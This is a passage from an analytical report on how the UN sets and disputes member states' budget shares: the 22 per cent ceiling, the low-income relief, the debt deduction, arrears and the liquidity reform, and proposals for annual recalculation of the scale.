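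Because of the credit, South Korea paid less in 2001 ($13.6 million) than Australia ($16.6 million), which had a smaller share. When the credit ended, the Assembly gave Brazil a lower share of 2.093 per cent for 2002 and postponed the full increase to 2003. Russia's share stayed at 1.200 per cent in all three years while those of most large payers moved slightly, which suggests that governments negotiated it directly. The method, which the UN still uses, therefore did not determine every percentage in its first three years.

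### A guard against dependence or a concession?

Holbrooke defended the lower ceiling as a return to the old principle that the UN should not depend too much on one member. If a single state provides a quarter of the budget, its refusal to pay can disrupt the whole organisation, and a lower ceiling reduces the damage. Biden gave the same reason in the Senate in February 2001, and also cited the growth of other economies since the early 1970s.

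The historical support for the principle is weaker than Holbrooke claimed. The 1946 instructions allow for a ceiling but do not mention dependence, and they state that a ceiling should not seriously obscure the link between contributions and capacity to pay. The Assembly did accept a ceiling in 1948, long before the arrears dispute, and it tied the 1957 and 1972 cuts to the ceiling to growth in membership. Concern about dependence can explain why there is a ceiling, but not why it should be a third, 30, 25 or 22 per cent, all of which the Assembly has endorsed at some point.

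The number for the last cut in the ceiling came from an American law. Helms told the Senate that the law "justifiably used the leverage of the United States". The Assembly's resolution confirms the connection, since it provides for a review at the end of 2003 and says that the Assembly may adjust the ceiling depending on the status of contributions and arrears. The Assembly would have had no reason to threaten its largest payer with a higher ceiling for not paying if the only aim had been to make the UN less dependent on that payer.

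Withholding money was not enough by itself. The United States was deeply in arrears in 1997, but the ceiling did not change. By 2000 Congress had authorised a specific payment, and Holbrooke's team had contacted almost every mission in New York. Turner's gift and the gradual increases then made the first years cheaper for the states with the most to lose.

The other members were in effect paying to receive money that the UN said it was already owed. The lower ceiling cost them about $34 million a year. Helms put the total annual saving to the United States at $170 million or more once the peacekeeping changes took full effect. At that rate, the United States would recover the $582 million instalment in under four years.

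The 2000 cut therefore fits the second reading much better than the first, while the earlier cuts are harder to classify. The settlement did not quickly clear the US debt to the regular budget, which was $165 million at the end of 2000 and, according to Browne and Blanchfield's figures, the same a year later. Most of the total US debt was for other accounts, mainly peacekeeping.

Congress has since made the new ceiling hard to reverse. The US Code's *Limitation on the United States share of assessments* (2002) forbids the State Department to pay more than 22 per cent of the regular budget. If the Assembly raised the ceiling, the United States would accumulate new arrears unless Congress changed the law.

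## What have states still fought over since the formula settled in 2001?

Governments agreed on the current method in December 2000 and have used it for every scale from 2001–2003 to 2025–2027. They committed to it only until 2006, but it has lasted mainly because they cannot agree on a replacement.

The General Assembly asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method in 2003 and has repeated the request in later resolutions. When it adopted the scale for 2022–2024 in December 2021, it recognised that the method could be improved and asked for recommendations by autumn 2024. The Committee reviewed the method in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but its members disagreed about most of it. According to the United Nations report on the 2024 session, the Committee put off six questions, including the debt deduction, the relief for low income per head and the ceilings, each time saying it would take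 the Assembly's guidance into account. The Assembly had given no recent guidance, and in December 2024 it adopted the same method again.

The formula stayed the same, but its effects changed considerably. The table shows how the effects of its two largest adjustments have changed since the 2007–2009 scale, using figures from the same report.

| Scale | Average income per head | States receiving relief | Points moved by the relief | Points moved by the 22 per cent ceiling |
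|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2009 | $5,630 | 132 | 9.287 | 8.467 |
| 2010–2012 | $6,988 | 134 | 9.564 | 5.625 |
| 2013–2015 | $8,647 | 130 | 9.598 | 2.489 |
| 2016–2018 | $10,186 | 131 | 10.132 | 0.762 |
| 2019–2021 | $10,440 | 130 | 9.647 | 1.838 |
| 2022–2024 | $10,944 | 131 | 9.433 | 2.841 |
| 2025–2027 | $11,685 | 130 | 7.897 | 3.283 |

In 2007–2009 the United States' share was about 30.5 per cent before the 22 per cent ceiling was applied, so other members had to cover 8.5 points. By 2016–2018 its share before the ceiling had fallen to 22.8 per cent, and the ceiling had little effect. The amount other members cover has since grown again. The relief for low income per head was between 9 and 10 points in most of these scales, then dropped to 7.9, largely because China stopped receiving it in one of the two runs of the formula and began to help pay for it. None of these shifts required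 a government to concede anything in a negotiation.

### Who gains from the present method

The Committee's report attributes arguments to "some members" and "other members" without naming their countries, but the financial interests behind the arguments are easier to identify. The next table compares shares of income with shares of the budget in the 2025–2027 scale. The European Union figures are sums for its 27 members.

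| | Share of members' income (per cent) | Share of the budget (per cent) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976 | 22.000 | 0.88 |
| European Union | 17.672 | 22.219 | 1.26 |
| China | 18.448 | 20.004 | 1.08 |
| Japan | 5.500 | 6.930 | 1.26 |
| Brazil | 1.864 | 1.411 | 0.76 |
| India | 3.153 | 1.106 | 0.35 |

The EU's members and Japan pay about a quarter more than their shares of income, so they would gain the most from narrower relief. As a bloc, the EU pays slightly more than the United States, though its income is much smaller.

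The other side has most of the votes. In the current scale, 130 of the 193 members, just over two thirds of the Assembly, receive relief for low income per head. Many of them negotiate through the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. China's position in the bloc has become awkward because it now pays more than its share of income.

The ceiling leaves the United States with little at stake in most of these disputes, although in 2000 it pushed for changes to both the relief and the debt deduction. At the close of the December 2024 session, its delegate spoke instead about his country's total assessed and voluntary funding, which he put at $13 billion for the previous year, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

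The result is a stalemate, because the states that pay extra lack the votes to reduce the relief, and the recipients have the votes to raise the ceiling but could lead the largest payer to withhold more money if they did.

### Relief for middle-income countries

Critics of the relief argue that it was meant for countries with low income per head and now goes to a much broader group. In the six-year run the threshold was $11,473, while the World Bank's line for low-income countries was $1,053. Of the 133 states that received relief in that run, 106 were middle-income countries. The 51 upper-middle-income recipients got about 2.8 of the 8.5 points of relief, or 32.4 per cent.

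Defenders reply that the relief already adjusts to growth. As a country's income per head rises, its reduction shrinks, and once the country crosses the threshold, it helps pay for other countries' relief. They also point out that the latest data reduced the total relief, and that many developing countries' shares have risen sharply in recent scales. They argue that any change should improve the method as a whole, not only lower the shares of states above the threshold.

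Each side describes the formula correctly. A country near the threshold, with an income of $10,000 per head, gets a reduction of only about 10 per cent. The upper-middle-income group still receives a third of the points because some of its economies are large, and Brazil alone gets 0.466 points.

The Committee has considered using one of the World Bank's income lines as the threshold. A threshold of $4,125, the top of the lower-middle-income band, would reduce the relief in the six-year run from 8.537 points to 2.965. The low-income line would reduce it to 0.131 points.

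Lowering the threshold would also hurt many of the countries that the critics want to protect, because a state's reduction depends on how far it is below the threshold. India, for example, keeps about 34 per cent of its debt-adjusted share under the present formula, which implies an income of roughly $2,000 per head. With a threshold of $4,125 it would keep

0.2 + 0.8 × (2,000 / 4,125) = 0.59,

or 59 per cent, and its share after this step would rise from about 1.05 per cent to 1.8. Raising the gradient to 100 per cent would not fully compensate, since India would still keep 48 per cent. Poorer members therefore have good reason to defend the present threshold alongside Brazil and Mexico, even though they might prefer the relief to favour them more.

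The Committee has agreed only that two other thresholds are possible. One is the average income per head after debt, which would trim the relief slightly. The other is a fixed amount adjusted for world inflation. As real incomes grew, fewer states would fall below this threshold, and a country's relief would no longer depend on how quickly the rest of the world was growing. According to the United Nations summary of its June 2025 session, the Committee listed both options again without recommending either.

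### Debt owed and debt repaid

The UN introduced the debt deduction in 1986 in response to a crisis in which several developing countries could not refinance their government debt. Separate figures for public external debt existed for only 37 members in 1985, so the UN used total external debt, including private borrowing. Because it also lacked figures on actual repayments, it assumed a repayment period of eight years.

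The World Bank now publishes the missing figures for 121 states. Some members of the Committee therefore want the UN to count only public debt, or to deduct the amount a country actually repays. The Committee agreed in the mid-1990s that actual repayments were the better measure, but the UN used them only for 1998. Using actual repayments again, with total debt, would cut the number of beneficiaries from 121 to 97.

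Some critics go further and would drop the deduction. They argue that private debt can increase a country's capacity to pay, because companies borrow to grow, and that the interest already reduces GNI. They also object that most of the relief goes to upper-middle-income countries, including some that lend large sums abroad. China, one of these lenders, receives the largest reduction. Basing the deduction on net debt would address this, but the UN's Statistics Division says it lacks enough comparable data.

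The defenders' best argument is that a rule that counted only repayments would give little help to a government that cannot repay its loans, because it would have few repayments to deduct. A country that comfortably repays large loans would get more help. The defenders also argue that private debt belongs in the calculation because GNI includes private income.

As a modest compromise, some members have suggested keeping the present method but replacing the assumed repayment period of eight years with the actual average of about 9.5. The UN would then deduct 10.5 per cent of a state's debt each year instead of 12.5. By a rough calculation, the adjustment would shift about 0.65 percentage points between states instead of 0.77, a difference worth some $4 million of the 2026 budget. The Committee has not recommended this change.

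### The ceiling

In December 2024, Egypt, speaking for the African Group, called the 22 per cent ceiling an "aberration" that benefits one country and said the Assembly should correct it.

Unlike the relief, the ceiling benefits only the United States, at the expense of nearly every other member. The EU, Japan, China and India would pay less if the Assembly raised it. But the Committee treats the level as a political decision for the Assembly, and American law forbids the State Department from paying a higher percentage.

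The case for the ceiling now rests less on capacity to pay than on how much influence states get for what they pay. Schaefer (2026), in testimony to the US House of Representatives, pointed out that the UN charges the United States more for the regular and peacekeeping budgets than it charges 184 other countries combined. The states with the smallest assessments each pay less than $40,000 to the regular budget and have the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. A lower percentage would only partly answer this argument, because it is about whether large payers should have more say.

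### A cap on how much extra a state pays

A newer proposal would limit the gap between a state's share of income and its share of the budget. The Committee first discussed this "safeguard measure" in 2022, after some members complained that most states above the threshold were paying about 30 per cent more than their shares of income. At the Committee's request, the Statistics Division calculated the effect of capping that excess at 20 per cent.

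Supporters say the cap would reinforce the principle of capacity to pay and leave the rest of the formula unchanged. The Statistics Division compared it to the ceiling for the least developed countries, and denied that it resembled the old scheme of limits on changes between scales. Opponents say it would add a major new element to the formula and cancel part of the relief for poorer states.

The opponents are right that other states would have to pay more. On the 2025–2027 figures, a 20 per cent cap would apply to nearly all the rich members except the United States and reduce their combined share by about 2.2 percentage points, or about $75 million of the 2026 budget. If the UN spread this amount over the remaining states in proportion to their shares, as it does with the 22 per cent ceiling, China would take on more than 60 per cent of it, and its share would rise from 20.0 to roughly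 21.4 per cent.

The Statistics Division also tested limits of 30 per cent above and 60 per cent below a state's share of income. Most rich states now pay 26 per cent more than their share of income, so the upper limit would not help them. If the lower limit means a state must pay at least 40 per cent of its income share, India's share of the budget would rise from 1.106 to 1.261 per cent. On current data, these limits would therefore mainly raise the bills of poorer countries.

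Other members noted in response that the shares of developing countries had increased significantly, and proposed an upper limit for the Group of 77 and China instead. They added that "transition economies" should not have to absorb the points. The Committee asked for calculations on this proposal too, and in June 2025 it again decided to study the question further.

### The 2024 fight over disputed territories

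Most of these disputes concern the parameters, but the most serious confrontation in 2024 was about the data, specifically which state's statistics should include a disputed territory.

In June 2024 one member of the Committee on Contributions demanded that its report include a text announcing several decisions that the Committee had not made. The text would have moved data on the following territories:

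- Mayotte, a French territory in the Indian Ocean, from France to the Comoros
- East Jerusalem from Israel to Palestine, and the Golan Heights from Israel to Syria
- Northern Cyprus to Cyprus, the Chagos Archipelago to Mauritius and Kosovo to Serbia

It would also have required the UN to use Russia's latest census and to align Ukraine's data with International Monetary Fund figures.

The member argued that the existing statistics potentially violated resolutions of the Security Council and the General Assembly. The other members did not support the text. One of them objected that the Russian census included the population of Crimea, contrary to the Assembly's resolution on Ukraine's territorial integrity. The member asked for a vote, and many others objected because the Committee normally avoids voting. The Committee could not vote because it lacked a quorum. The member then dissociated himself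 from the calculated scale.

The UN department that prepares the statistics replied that it follows the Assembly's resolutions and the advice of the UN's lawyers, and that its figures imply no opinion on the legal status of any territory. This is a sensible position for a statistical office, but even if the statisticians take no view on sovereignty, they still have to assign each territory's income and people to some state or leave them out.

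Money probably explains little of the demand, because a state that gained a territory in the statistics would usually gain income as well and could end up with a larger bill. Russia's census is a partial exception. The text linked it directly to the relief for low income per head, and a larger population would lower Russia's measured income per head. Russia's share rose by only about 6 per cent at the relief step, much less than the shares of states above the threshold in both runs. This suggests that Russia was below the threshold in one run, so a different population figure could have affected its relief.

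The Committee's report does not name the member, but Russia brought a related complaint to the Fifth Committee in December. Its amendment called for respect for Assembly and Security Council resolutions, and for holding managers accountable when breaches affected population data, other statistics or the calculation of the scale. It did not list any territories. Russia said it opposed double standards in data collection. Ukraine's delegate said Russia's aim was to "unjustly accuse" the UN of bias.

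The Fifth Committee rejected the amendment by 67 votes to 21, with 51 abstentions. More delegations supported it or abstained than opposed it, so the complaint had some sympathy, or at least many states did not want to take a side. Far fewer opposed the scale itself, which passed by 151 votes to 5 in the Committee and 157 to 5 in the Assembly. Belarus, the Comoros, Nicaragua, Russia and Sudan voted against it in the Committee, while Togo abstained. Russia also dissociated itself from the separate peacekeeping scale but let it pass without a vote.

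The vote left every percentage unchanged, but it broke with the practice of settling budget questions by consensus. At the end of the session, the EU complained that votes were becoming more common.

### Arrears and the right to vote

A state can accept its share and still not pay it. At the end of May 2024, members owed $4.4 billion for the regular budget, peacekeeping and the international tribunals. Two years later they owed $6.5 billion, according to the EU's statement in the United Nations' *Amid Record High Arrears, UN Struggling to Survive as Organization*.

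Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that owes at least two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. This is the Charter's only penalty for not paying, and the Assembly can let the state vote anyway if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control.

In practice the rule has mostly affected poor countries with small debts. In June 2024 Afghanistan and Venezuela had no vote. Afghanistan needed to pay $227,905 to get its vote back, and the Committee could not agree whether to recommend an exemption. It did recommend exemptions for the Comoros, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Somalia, which together owed about $2 million and had each been over the limit for more than 30 consecutive years. Somalia had begun to reduce its debt under a ten-year plan and paid almost $700,000 in May 2024, more than four times the annual amount it had promised.

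The United States owes about two thousand times as much as those three countries combined. It owed $4.26 billion on 30 September 2026, $2.95 billion of it for peacekeeping and $1.31 billion for the regular budget, according to a Congressional Research Service study cited in Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

Part of the peacekeeping debt comes from a dispute over the American percentage. In 1994, Congress limited American payments to 25 per cent of the peacekeeping budget, but the UN now charges the United States 26.15 per cent. Over the years, this gap has produced more than $1 billion in arrears, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026).

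The regular budget debt is harder to explain this way, because the United States itself demanded the 22 per cent rate in 2000. It paid nothing towards the 2025 regular budget, for which it owed $827 million, according to ARY News' *UN seeks clarity on when US will pay dues, and how much*. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2025) notes that the president's budget request for 2026 would have ended the funding altogether. The Trump administration was reviewing US participation in international organisations in general, and a lower rate might not have persuaded it to pay.

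The United States is now close to the limit in Article 19. Schaefer put its assessments for the regular and peacekeeping budgets at about $2.2 billion for 2026. Two years at that rate would be $4.4 billion, only slightly more than it owed at the end of September. The comparison is rough because the UN uses the exact bills for the two preceding years. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* reported a former UN official's warning that the United States could lose its vote in January. It would struggle to get an exemption because other members regard it as able to pay.

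### The cash crisis and the rule on unspent funds

Even after the Assembly approves a budget, unpaid dues limit what the UN can spend. At the end of September 2025, 57 states still owed $1.87 billion for the regular budget, of which the United States owed $1.5 billion, according to the United Nations' *With Member States Still Owing $1.87 Billion in Mandatory Contributions*. The year ended with record regular budget arrears of about $1.6 billion. In January 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned member states of "imminent financial collapse", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

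The shortage also changes who finances the organisation. If every other state had paid its full 2025 bill, China would have supplied 25.6 per cent of the money instead of the 20 per cent in the scale. By May 2026 the UN also owed countries that send peacekeepers roughly $483 million for their equipment, and the Group of 77 complained that developing countries were in effect financing the missions.

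An old accounting rule made the shortage worse. At the end of each budget period the UN had to credit its members for any part of the budget it hadn't spent, even if it had never received that money. Suppose the Assembly approved $100 million, members paid $80 million and the UN spent $75 million. The UN then owed its members $25 million in credits, although it had only $5 million left. The credits reduced members' next payments, including those of states in arrears.

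On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only when it has the cash. In the example, it would return $5 million. The UN had expected to give back $1.5 billion within 12 months and now expects to return about $320 million, according to the United Nations' *Fifth Committee Approves Landmark Decision to Ease UN’s Chronic Liquidity Crisis*.

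The Fifth Committee agreed on this reform by consensus, after what Japan's delegate described as several nights in the basement. The Group of 77 and China had proposed a pilot, Japan had supported a new method, and the United Kingdom had asked for safeguards so that the change would not discourage prompt payment. An urgent deadline helped. It probably also helped that the reform left every state's percentage unchanged, whereas any change to the scale formula makes some states pay a larger share.

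The reform does not make states pay. Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026) reported that the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said it prevented a sinking but did not solve all the problems. At the time, the regular budget had only enough cash to last until the end of August.

The situation improved somewhat in September 2026, when the United States paid $725 million to the regular budget and $102 million for peacekeeping, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). Prokerala's *India urges all members to pay UN dues on time* (2026) reported that China, which pays in full but had also paid late, sent its dues for the year shortly before the Assembly's high-level meetings. By October, regular budget arrears had fallen to $1.46 billion, but peacekeeping arrears had risen from about $3.5 billion at the end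 of April to $4.1 billion, according to Bhardwaj's *India flags UN financial crisis as budget arrears hit $1.46 billion* (2026).

### The review due in 2027

In its December 2024 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Committee on Contributions to review the method again by the eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly must also adopt the scale for 2028–2030 at that session.

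The Committee made little progress in June 2025. It repeated its earlier conclusions almost word for word and decided to consider further "the scope of any reform". It also put every element of the method on the agenda for its next session, scheduled for 1 to 19 June 2026. The Fifth Committee could then take up the results in its main session, which runs from 5 October to 14 December, according to the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*. In its October statement to the Fifth Committee on the UN's finances, India called for full and timely payment and noted that one state owed over 90 per cent of the regular budget arrears.

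If governments give the Committee no new instructions by June 2027, it can produce the next scale by running the existing formula again, probably with incomes for 2020 to 2025. So states that want a different method have to win agreement on a specific change, while those that prefer the present one only have to block it.

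## Why does the UN not update the scale automatically every year?

The UN could update the scale every year with little extra work, because its experts already do the calculation. The Committee on Contributions meets every June, whether or not a new scale is due. The annexes to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions, 85th session (2–20 June 2025)* (2025) include a 2025 update of the 2025–2027 scale and a comparison with the percentages that the General Assembly adopted six months earlier. But the update does not change any state's bill.

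The Committee first considered automatic annual recalculation in 1997. It has returned to the idea many times and found considerable practical drawbacks. In June 2025 it again put the question off for further study, according to the United Nations summary of that session.

### How the base periods would roll forward

Under the proposal, the Assembly would still fix the method for three years. Before the second and third years, the UN would drop the oldest year from each base period, add the newest one and run the formula again. The United Nations report on the 2024 session uses the 2022–2024 scale as an example.

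| Calculated in | Applies to | Six-year run | Three-year run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2022 | 2014–2019 | 2017–2019 |
| 2022 | 2023 | 2015–2020 | 2018–2020 |
| 2023 | 2024 | 2016–2021 | 2019–2021 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 2017–2022 | 2020–2022 |

In practice the UN used the first row from 2022 through 2024, then skipped to the last row. The newest incomes in the scale were therefore three years old in 2022 and five years old in 2024. With annual recalculation they would always be three years old.

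Annual updates would also change shares in smaller steps. A new scale now replaces all the income data in the three-year run and half of the data in the six-year run. Since each run counts for half of the final share, three quarters of the income data, by weight, change at once. An annual update would replace a third of the data in the three-year run and a sixth in the six-year run, or one quarter by weight.

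### Fresher data and faster relief

Supporters in the Committee argue that annual recalculation would better measure states' capacity to pay, especially after conflicts, natural disasters or pandemics. They also argue that it would incorporate revisions to earlier statistics and match the UN's budget, which the Assembly now adopts every year.

Annual recalculation would bring relief sooner, but only by a year on average. Suppose a war halves a country's income in 2020 and the country recovers the next year. The bad year lowers its average income by a sixth in the three-year run and by a twelfth in the six-year run, or by about 12.5 per cent overall. On the present timetable, this reduction would apply from 2025 to 2027, followed by one of about 4 per cent from 2028 to 2030, when 2020 is only in the six-year run. With annual recalculation, the country would get the same two reductions for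 three years each, but starting two years earlier, in 2023. Relief would arrive one year earlier after a shock in 2021 and no earlier after a shock in 2022.

Newer data do not always lower the share of a country in trouble, either. Ukraine's output fell by an average of 4.2 per cent a year in real terms between 2017 and 2022, a period that includes the first year of the full-scale Russian invasion. But prices rose so much faster than the currency lost value that Ukraine's income in dollars still grew, and its share of the budget rose from 0.056 to 0.074 per cent, an increase of 32 per cent.

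Annual updating would also change how much each state pays between the current three-yearly updates. If China's last increase had come in three equal annual steps, its share in 2024 would have been about 3.2 points higher, or about $100 million. Japan's would have been about 0.7 points lower, saving it roughly $23 million. Equal steps are a simplification, but a three-year scale clearly favours states whose shares are rising, because they pay the old rate for longer, and costs those whose shares are falling.

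### Drawbacks of updating and drawbacks of voting

Many members of the Committee oppose annual recalculation. Some of the problems they list would arise even if the update were fully automatic, while others arise only because the Assembly would have to approve it.

The main problem with annual updating itself is that it would make national contributions less stable and predictable, which could complicate national budgets. This matters less for most large payers, because their bills already change every year with the size of the UN budget. Between 2025 and 2026 the budget fell by about 7 per cent, and so did every member's gross bill. Spread evenly over three years, the last change of scale would have lowered Germany's share by about 2.4 per cent a year and Japan's by almost 5 per cent. Viet Nam's share, which rose by 71 per cent, would have grown by nearly 20 per cent a year. Such yearly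 increases would be hard to budget for, but a single increase of 71 per cent is not much easier.

Annual recalculation would require organisations that borrow the UN scale to update their own contributions more often. The members of the UN climate convention agreed on one indicative scale for 2024 and 2025, but the UN scale changed between the two years. UNFCCC's *Revised indicative contributions for 2025* (2025) explains that the convention's secretariat then revised the 2025 figures. It would have to make such revisions routinely if the UN scale changed every year.

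The United Nations' *Implementation of General Assembly resolutions 55/235 and 55/236* (2024) derives the peacekeeping rates for 2025–2027 from the regular scale. Permanent members of the Security Council pay a surcharge that covers discounts for poorer states. For example, in the United Nations assessment for the observer force on the Golan Heights for January to June 2026, China's regular rate of 20.004 per cent becomes a peacekeeping rate of 23.766 per cent.

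If the scale changed every January, the UN could not send peacekeeping bills for a period running past December, because it would not yet know the new rates. It would have to bill at least twice a year, in January and July, for no more than six months each time. Opponents worry about the effect on missions' cash. But much of this problem comes from the timing of the vote. If the UN published binding percentages in June, it could calculate a bill for the following twelve months, with one rate for each half.

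Annual updates would also require the Assembly to approve a scale every year, and the Committee might need longer sessions and more support staff. The UN might also have to amend rule 160 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, which normally rules out a general revision of the scale within three years. Supporters could argue that putting new data into an unchanged method is not a general revision. Opponents could reasonably reply that every percentage in the table could change.

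An annual vote would also let governments reopen the method every autumn, or force a dispute over statistics as Russia did in 2024. The Committee does not list this drawback. The three-year rule limits how often governments can do either.

The Assembly could avoid most of these problems by adopting the method for three years and delegating the yearly calculation to the Committee, which includes the degree of delegation in its own list of considerations. But the calculation still involves judgement, especially over exchange rates. With full delegation, the Committee's 18 experts would make these choices every year without an Assembly vote on the results. Governments that regard the scale as the Assembly's prerogative are unlikely to accept this easily.

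### Why shares jump

Supporters also expect annual recalculation to smooth out large changes between scales. It would help with changes that come from gradual growth or decline, but some come from discontinuities in the formula.

The largest break is at the threshold for the low per capita income adjustment. A state just below it gets almost no reduction but pays nothing towards other states' relief, while a state just above it has to help pay. On the data for 2025–2027, this raises the latter's share by 22.7 per cent in the six-year run and by about 14 per cent (estimated from Australia's results) in the three-year run. A state that received a sizeable reduction before crossing the threshold loses that as well.

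The Committee's review of the new scale identifies six states that crossed the threshold in one of the runs.

| Member state | Change in share of income (per cent) | Change in share of the budget (per cent) | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guyana | +60.2 | +175.0 | Above, three-year run |
| China | +10.6 | +31.1 | Above, three-year run |
| Romania | +7.3 | +14.7 | Above, six-year run |
| Russia | −0.2 | +12.2 | Above, three-year run |
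| Mauritius | −15.8 | −47.4 | Below, three-year run |
| Argentina | −16.2 | −31.8 | Below, six-year run |

Russia's share of members' income fell slightly, but its bill rose by an eighth. Guyana, where an oil boom produced real growth of 21.5 per cent a year, crossed a second threshold at about the same time, when the World Bank reclassified it as a high-income country. It therefore also lost its deduction for external debt.

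When a country as large as China crosses the income threshold, other states' shares change too. Norway's share of income was almost the same in both scales, but its share of the budget fell by 3.8 per cent, mainly because China now helped pay for the relief in one run of the formula. Most rich states' shares of the budget were about 31 per cent higher than their shares of income in the 2022–2024 scale, and are now 26 per cent higher.

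A smaller break occurs at the floor of 0.001 per cent. The scale has only three decimal places, so a state that leaves the floor must move to at least 0.002 per cent, which at least doubles its share. This happened to Djibouti, although its share of income had grown by only 9.2 per cent. The Committee considered four decimal places, which would allow smaller steps, but noted that the sums were small and within every state's means. Djibouti's increase is worth about $34,500 of the 2026 budget, so the Committee was probably right to keep three decimal places.

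Large changes can also occur without a country crossing the threshold. Viet Nam stayed below it in both runs, but its assessed share rose by 71 per cent because its share of income grew by 40 per cent and its relief shrank as it became richer.

The two base periods soften the threshold jump. When a country's income grows quickly, its three-year average usually crosses the threshold before its six-year average does, so the country takes the jump in two halves. Some members of the Committee therefore think the present method already softens the jump enough. Annual recalculation could not divide it further, because a country is either above or below the threshold in each run of the formula. A country whose income stayed close to the threshold might even jump up and down more often, because the UN would test it every year instead of every third year.

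### How China went from 15.254 to 20.004 per cent

In the 2025–2027 scale, China's share of the UN budget exceeded 20 per cent for the first time. Economic growth, which The Japan Times (2024) gave as the reason, directly explains only about a third of the increase. China's share of members' income rose from 16.687 to 18.448 per cent. If its share of the budget had grown in the same proportion, it would have risen by 1.6 points, to about 16.9 per cent. The other 3.1 points come from the later steps of the formula, mainly because China had crossed the threshold.

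The United Nations report gives China's shares only as averages of the two runs, so the separate results below are inferences. China's share rose unusually little at the last step, which suggests that it reached the 22 per cent ceiling in the three-year run. If so, its share in the six-year run was 18.008 per cent. The earlier stages can be estimated by working backwards, using Australia's results to gauge how much each step raised the shares of states above the threshold.

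| Stage (per cent) | Three-year run (inferred) | Six-year run (inferred) | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the debt-burden adjustment | 18.8 | 17.9 | 18.354 |
| After the low per capita income adjustment | 21.4 | 17.2 | 19.319 |
| After the floor and the ceiling for least developed countries | 21.5 | 17.3 | 19.374 |
| After the 22 per cent ceiling | 22.0 | 18.0 | 20.004 |

China paid about 2.6 points towards other states' relief in the three-year run but received about 0.7 points of relief in the six-year run. Its assessed shares in the two runs therefore differ by four points, although its shares of income differ by only about one.

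Population figures provide a check on the reconstruction, because it does not use them. China's reduction from 17.9 to 17.2 per cent in the six-year run means that its income per head, after debt, was about $10,950, some $500 below the threshold. Together with China's share of income, this implies that it has 18.5 per cent of the members' population. China's published average income share and income per head imply almost exactly the same figure.

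Without the ceiling, China's three-year result would have been about 22.4 per cent. The ceiling therefore probably lowers China's share in the final scale by around 0.2 percentage points, which saves it nearly $8 million of the 2026 budget. The United States saves far more, but the ceiling has now begun to limit a second country's share.

China is still so close to the threshold that its next share is hard to predict. By a rough calculation on the current data, it would pay about 19.2 per cent if its income per head were just below the threshold in both runs, and about 21.9 per cent if it were just above in both. A small movement in the exchange rate could therefore change what China pays by more than $90 million a year.

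### The scheme of limits

The UN once limited large changes more directly. Starting with the 1986–1988 scale, a scheme of limits restricted how far a state's share could rise or fall from one scale to the next. If the formula produced a larger change, the state's share moved only as far as the limit, and other states made up the difference.

This could distort the scale. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and the formula raises a state's share from 1 to 2 per cent. The state pays 1.1 per cent in the first scale, 1.21 in the second and 1.33 in the third. It reaches 2 per cent only in the eighth scale, more than 20 years later, even if its relative income never changes again. Until then, other states pay the difference. Two states with the same income, population and debt could also pay different amounts for years, only because one started from a lower share.

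The Assembly decided to phase out the scheme because it was complex and created its own distortions. It removed half of the scheme's effect in the 1995–1997 scale and the rest in 1998–2000. In the second stage it also set a 15 per cent limit on the additional points allocated to developing countries that had benefited from the scheme. The last effects disappeared in the 2001–2003 scale, which probably contributed to the steep increases for Brazil and South Korea.

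Annual recalculation would make changes in members' rates smaller by using newer data, whereas the scheme of limits did so by overriding the data. With a 10 per cent limit, China would now pay 16.8 per cent instead of 20.0, and the other members would together have to pay about $111 million more for the 2026 budget. The Committee's members agree on few questions about reform, but in both 2024 and 2025 they agreed that the method should not include a scheme of limits.

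### Two ways to remove the threshold jump

The jump is a side effect of an earlier fix to the relief for low income per head. Until 1979, all members shared the cost of this relief, except those affected by the floor or the ceilings. A country slightly below the threshold could therefore pay more towards the relief than it received. To prevent this, the UN began to charge only the states above the threshold, so a country's assessment jumped when it crossed.

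The Committee has discussed two alternatives. The first, absorption by all, would return to the old rule and spread the cost over every member. The second, indirect redistribution, would work like the debt-burden adjustment, with the UN subtracting the relief from poorer states' incomes and then recalculating everyone's share of the smaller total.

Let *s* be a state's share before the relief, *r* its own reduction as a fraction of that share, and *R* the total relief as a fraction of the whole scale. In the six-year run *R* was 0.085. If the UN spread the cost in proportion to shares before the relief, the new shares would be

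- *s* × (1 − *r* + *R*) under absorption by all
- *s* × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *R*) under indirect redistribution

The next table applies these expressions to the six-year run. Like the Committee's illustration of the jump, it treats the United States the same as any other payer, so the increase for states above the threshold under the present rule is 13.6 per cent instead of the actual 22.7 per cent.

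| Income per head, after debt | Present rule (per cent) | Absorption by all (per cent) | Indirect redistribution (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | −66.1 | −57.5 | −62.9 |
| $5,000 | −45.1 | −36.6 | −40.0 |
| $10,000 | −10.3 | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Just below $11,473 | 0 | +8.5 | +9.3 |
| Above $11,473 | +13.6 | +8.5 | +9.3 |

Both methods remove the jump, since a state's share changes by the same percentage just below the threshold as just above it. They also bring back the problem the UN solved in 1979. States with incomes between about $10,250 and $11,473 per head would officially receive relief but end up with higher shares.

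The two methods differ mainly in their effect on the poorest states. Absorption by all raises every state's bill by the same fraction of its original share, which is a large increase for a state that now keeps only a third of that share. Indirect redistribution raises the bill by a fraction of the share left after the relief. India's share after this step is now 1.05 per cent, and it would rise to about 1.32 per cent under absorption by all and about 1.15 per cent under indirect redistribution.

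Some members of the Committee have reservations about both proposals because many large changes reflect real growth in capacity to pay. Other members point to the large swings in the bills of states that cross the threshold. Indirect redistribution seems like the better fix because it removes the jump and costs the poorest members less. But it would still raise the shares of most states that now receive relief, and those states have the votes to block it.

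## Where have formulas been left to update shares by themselves, and did bargaining fall?

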